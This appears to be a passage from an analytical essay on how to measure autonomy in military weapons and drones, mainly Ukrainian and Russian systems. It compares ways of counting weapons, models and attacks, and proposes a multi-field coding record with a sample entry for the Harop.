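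These counts come from one coder judging ten rows, so they do not measure agreement between coders. They suggest where a trial with two coders should concentrate. For target selection, the coders could record the last thing a person chose before the attack instead of a level. For the Switchblade this was an individual object, for the Spiderweb drones probably an aircraft or a group of them, and for the Molniya a site. For the Harpy it was a type of radar within an area, and for the Phalanx in automatic mode a set of limits on speed.

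## From scores for single weapons to a trend across armed forces

To tell whether an army is moving towards fighting without people, researchers have to combine the scores for its weapons and compare them over time. Even if coders agreed on every score, the result would depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

### Weapons, models and attacks

A hypothetical force has 120 weapon systems, of which 20, or 16.7 per cent, can engage targets alone. It then buys 9,500 drones that pilots steer to their targets and 500 that can engage alone. Now 520 of its 10,120 weapons can engage alone, so their share has fallen to 5.1 per cent even though their number has grown 26-fold. An analyst tracking the share would report that the force has become less autonomous, while one tracking the number would report that it has become more so.

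The share also rises if models are counted instead of individual weapons. Suppose the original 120 systems belonged to 12 models, two of which could engage alone, and the purchase added one model that could and one that could not. The share would rise from 2 in 12 (16.7 per cent) to 3 in 14 (21.4 per cent). Roff's and SIPRI's catalogues counted roughly this way, so a purchase of 10,000 drones might have added only one or two entries.

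Counting attacks gives a different result again. In its first month at war, the invented force launches 500 of its piloted drones and 400 of its autonomous ones, and keeps the rest in storage. The autonomous drones make 44 per cent of the attacks. Their share of the hits could be larger, because CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 75 piloted drones and 300 autonomous ones would hit their targets.

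| What the analyst counts | Total | Autonomous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons before the purchase | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |
| Weapons after the purchase | 10,120 | 520 | 5.1% |
| Models after the purchase | 14 | 3 | 21.4% |
| Attacks in the first month | 900 | 400 | 44.4% |
| Successful attacks in the first month | 375 | 300 | 80.0% |

The last two rows assume that the 400 drones chose their own targets. If operators approved every attack, the autonomous share of attacks would be zero, even with the same drones.

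Ukraine's figures raise similar problems. Its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones, so the AI-enhanced share was about half of one per cent. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, cautions that the true total may be much higher (Breaking Defense, 2025). The figure also counts drones with AI guidance, and people still decided whether to engage.

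By 2026 Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 AI-capable Hornet drones in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The source said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and can reportedly detect, track and engage targets by itself. The source's statement does not establish how often a person had already chosen the target.

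The Hornets are still a small part of the drone war. The total in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026) covers January to 22 June. At that rate, 10,000 Hornets would account for only about 2 per cent of three months' strikes, even if every one hit. But most drones cannot fly nearly as far, so the Hornet's share of attacks on distant supply lines must be much larger. A measure of the trend should therefore separate attacks by range or purpose.

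Ukraine already collects much of what an attack count would need. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by drone video. A central system records every unit's confirmed hits, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* (2026). These records leave out misses, so they overrepresent drones that hit more often. They may also omit some autonomous attacks, because a drone that has lost its link cannot send back video of its own strike, so another drone has to film it.

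*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes the widely quoted share in its title to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. The share does not measure autonomy because it includes both piloted and autonomous drones. It could reach 100 per cent while a person still chose every target.

### A top rank that weapons reached decades ago

Boulanin and Verbruggen date the first generation of loitering weapons to the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Harpy, from that generation, compares radar signals with a list, yet it already has the highest possible level for navigation, target selection and engagement. A government that had planned to raise the alarm when an army first fielded an offensive weapon with the human out of the loop would have done so about three decades ago.

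Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, make the related complaint that definitions like the Pentagon's cover missile interceptors, anti-radar missiles and landmines, many of them decades old. They argue that such a definition, read literally, could even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda.

Despite this ceiling, the top rank can still be used to track growth in the number of weapons in it, the number of countries that own them or the number of attacks they make. But it cannot separate the Harpy from Russia's V2U, which Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, calls a "qualitative departure" from remotely piloted drones. The two weapons differ in what they attack and where. The Harpy looks for radar transmissions, while V2Us have reportedly chosen parked vehicles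 and people in a village market. A useful new threshold would have to be based on such differences, for example on whether a weapon selects people or ordinary vehicles in a populated area with nobody supervising it.

### Changes that a yes-or-no code misses

Large changes can also happen below the top rank without affecting a score. Automatic target recognition has existed since the 1970s. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the software in deployed weapons compared objects with stored signatures, and mostly recognised large military objects such as tanks, aircraft and submarines. They found machine learning for target recognition only in experimental research, and thought armed forces were unlikely to field it soon.

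By 2026, CSIS was describing AI target recognition as "already routine" in Ukraine. A catalogue with a single column for target recognition would list "yes" for weapons with either the old or the new software, so it would not record the change.

A drone can also remain classed as human-in-the-loop while its software steers for longer after the last human decision. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers extended the distance at which drones recognise a target from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. If the pilot confirms the target as soon as the drone recognises it and the software then steers, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour now travels for up to 72 seconds between the pilot's decision and impact, compared with about 11 seconds before.

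Adding an error rate would help only if the coder also recorded the surroundings. Conn and colleagues ask what a recognition rate of 96 per cent would mean. Suppose software correctly classifies 96 per cent of the vehicles it may attack and 96 per cent of those it may not. In a desert with five vehicles, four of them permitted targets, about 99 per cent of the vehicles it marks for attack would be permitted targets. In a town with 200 vehicles, four of them permitted targets, it would mark about four permitted vehicles and eight others, so only about a third of its choices would be right.

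### New software in old drones

Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one, and that autonomy may be just a setting. According to a separate article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, the same hardware could work in either role, depending on its control software.

If the 9,500 piloted drones in the hypothetical force already had suitable cameras and computers, one software update could raise the share of weapons able to engage targets on their own from 5.1 to 99 per cent overnight. The force would not have bought anything, and satellite photographs of its warehouses would not show the change.

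Upgrades that need new parts are easier to follow. Standalone software from Ukrainian companies often comes in modules smaller than a bar of soap, each with a chip and sometimes a camera. Khomenko (2025) reports in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine’s Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems* that the software company Auterion planned to deliver 33,000 modules to Ukraine by the end of 2025, ten times as many as in its previous shipments. A count of new drones could miss them all if Ukraine fitted them to drones it already had. A catalogue should therefore also count modules and record which weapons they went into.

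Most arms-control agreements have relied on counting weapons that inspectors can recognise, according to *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, an article from NATO's air power centre, JAPCC. Kallenborn suggests examining how forces use weapons instead. Investigators could recover flight logs and components from wreckage, although some drones encrypt their data or destroy themselves. They could also look for reactions too fast for a person. Hundreds of drones attacking together probably do not have a pilot each, but drones on preprogrammed routes might look similar. These methods only work once a weapon has been used, so they reveal an update only after the fighting has begun.

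### The people behind each drone

A force whose weapons score high on autonomy may still need many people. CSIS describes a crew of three to six for a typical strike with one small drone. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. If software replaced the pilot in a crew of four, the drone's navigation score could rise from the bottom of the scale to the top, while the crew would shrink by only a quarter.

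In December 2024, Ukraine carried out what CSIS calls the first fully unmanned operation, near the village of Lyptsi. Dozens of ground robots and small drones cleared mines and attacked Russian positions without any infantry. Soldiers still took part by operating the machines remotely, away from the front.

Drone forces have grown as their machines have become more capable. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, counts more than 60 Ukrainian drone formations created from 2023, before Ukraine made drone forces a separate branch of its military in June 2024. Bondar reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists, including civilians, by 2030. Autonomy can also widen the pool of operators. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas they previously needed extensive flight practice.

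Crew size alone understates how much labour autonomy saves. With a crew of four and a success rate of 15 per cent, a force needs an average of 6.7 flights for each hit, or about 27 person-flights. At 75 per cent, it needs 1.3 flights, or about five person-flights, so the same four people can achieve five times as many hits in the same number of flights. A measure of whether a small group could use force without the cooperation of other soldiers should include the number of people per successful attack and record which of them could stop it by refusing to do their job.

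Some of the people who control an attack are far from the weapon. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. If software replaced the commander, who has the most authority over the attack, while pilots still flew the drones, a weapon catalogue might show no change.

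### A record in place of a level

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. A record with several fields would be more useful for measuring a trend than another attempt at such a benchmark. Lundgren and Wood provide part of that record's structure by starting with a basic definition of an autonomous weapon and adding fields for its level of autonomy, the functions it performs and the kind of target it attacks. But they leave users to define the levels, so two analysts could fill in the fields differently for the same weapon.

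*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which concerns AI agents in institutions rather than weapons, also mostly avoids a single overall level because risk comes from combinations of properties. It lists task length, the range of possible actions, the openness of the environment, delegated authority, and the ability to create further agents. The first four have close equivalents in an attack.

A record suited to weapons would contain:

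- **Function profile.** Coders give navigation, target selection and engagement separate scores for capability, authorised mode and observed use. Capability refers to a weapon in working order, since, as Lundgren and Wood point out, an autonomous weapon that breaks down should not drop out of the category.
- **Discretion.** Coders list the permitted types of target, the search area in square kilometres, the longest time without supervision, and whether civilians are likely to be present.
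- **People.** They record how many people an attack requires, what each does, and whether software outside the weapon makes any of the decisions.
- **Evidence.** They enter the lowest and highest score that the sources allow, and grade the evidence for each function.
- **Second opinion.** Two people code the same file independently and publish their agreement for each function.
- **Dates.** They recode everything on fixed days, such as 30 June and 31 December, and name the software version if they know it.

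A coder can fill some of these fields from official descriptions. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's account that the drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures, and that their software identifies military equipment during the final approach. This helps the coder score navigation and identification. To score target selection, the coder would also have to find out whether a person confirms what the software has identified.

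Naming the version matters because reports about one weapon may describe different machines. Bondar writes that intercepted V2Us lacked the components an operator would need to control them, but other accounts describe a V2U with a modem and a manual mode. Russia may have built both. Cataloguing each examined drone separately would allow both findings to be recorded without the contradiction that a single "V2U" entry would create.

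Because the weapons are changing so quickly, coders should recode them at least twice a year. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI targeting spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to medium-range ones in 2026. If the coding rules change, coders should also recode the previous edition.

The totals have to be ranges too. Suppose investigators examine 100 attacks in one year and find that the weapon chose its target in 20, a person chose it in 50, and 30 are unclear. The autonomous share is between 20 and 50 per cent. If the next year's numbers are 30, 45 and 25, the share is between 30 and 55 per cent. The confirmed cases have risen by half, but the true share could have fallen from 50 to 30 per cent. A chart that left out the unclear cases would show only a rise.

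### A sample record

Public evidence establishes some details of Azerbaijan's April 2016 attacks with the Harop, an Israeli successor to the Harpy, but not others. The evidence comes from Boulanin and Verbruggen, and the levels follow the condensed Sheridan–Verplank list (5 if a human must approve the action, 6 if a human can only veto it, and 7 or higher if neither applies).

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
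|---|---|---|
| Weapon and software | Harop, software version unknown | Good for the model |
| Attacks | Six targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, April 2016 | Press reports |
| Capability | Navigation 7+, target selection 7+, engagement 7+ | Fairly good |
| Authorised mode | Unclear | Azerbaijan's orders are not public |
| Observed use | Navigation 1–6, target selection 1–6, engagement 5–6 | Reports of a "human-in-the-loop" mode |
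| Permitted targets | Apparently only air defences when acting alone; also vehicles and other high-value targets under supervision | Fairly good for the weapon, unclear for Azerbaijan's orders |
| Targets hit | Included a bus carrying volunteers, artillery, air defences and a runway | Press reports |
| Search area | Set before launch, size unknown | Weak |
| Time without supervision | Possibly the whole search when acting alone; the last few seconds under supervision | Fairly good for the weapon |
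| Civilians likely to be present | Unclear | None |
| People per attack | Unknown, but at least one operator | Weak |
| Second coder | None yet | – |

A three-category count would reduce this to one word, which would be "out" if the coder went by capability and "in" or "on" if the coder went by the 2016 attacks. The record keeps the two answers separate and shows that the most useful missing fact is whether the operator had to confirm each target or could only call off the attack.

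### Cost and remaining weaknesses

SIPRI's study of 381 systems took a year. If two coders each spent four hours on each of Ukraine's 400 or so types of drone, one round of scoring would take 3,200 hours, and two rounds a year would require about four people working full-time. One person spending 15 minutes on each type could sort them into "in", "on" and "out of the loop" in 100 hours.

Coding every attack would take any research group too long. At five minutes each, Ukraine's confirmed strikes from 2025 would take 68,000 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the autonomous share to within about three percentage points, if the files showed whether a person or the drone chose each target. Ukraine's armed forces could draw such a sample from their own records, and could make the coding much easier by logging each drone's mode. Outside researchers would have to rely on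 the videos the military chose to publish, and a larger sample would not correct for that selection bias.

More fields also mean more blanks, as in the Harop's record. Armed forces have reasons to keep their rules secret, or to exaggerate how closely people supervise their weapons. Coders would still disagree about whether a stored target profile counts as a human choice. Anyone ranking armed forces by their profiles would still have to weight the functions.

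The three-category count takes little work and is easy to explain, and researchers could extend it back to the Phalanx in 1980, when nobody was recording search areas or software versions. Coders may agree more often with only three categories, though nobody has tested this. The count is good enough for a yearly overview of what armies own, if researchers report the number of weapons, their share and the number of models side by side.

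The count leaves out too much to show whether armies are learning to fight without people. On a limited budget, it would be best to keep the simple count for whole arsenals and complete the full record for the few dozen weapons that armies use most, along with a sample of their attacks. Coders can always derive the three categories from the full record, but not the reverse.
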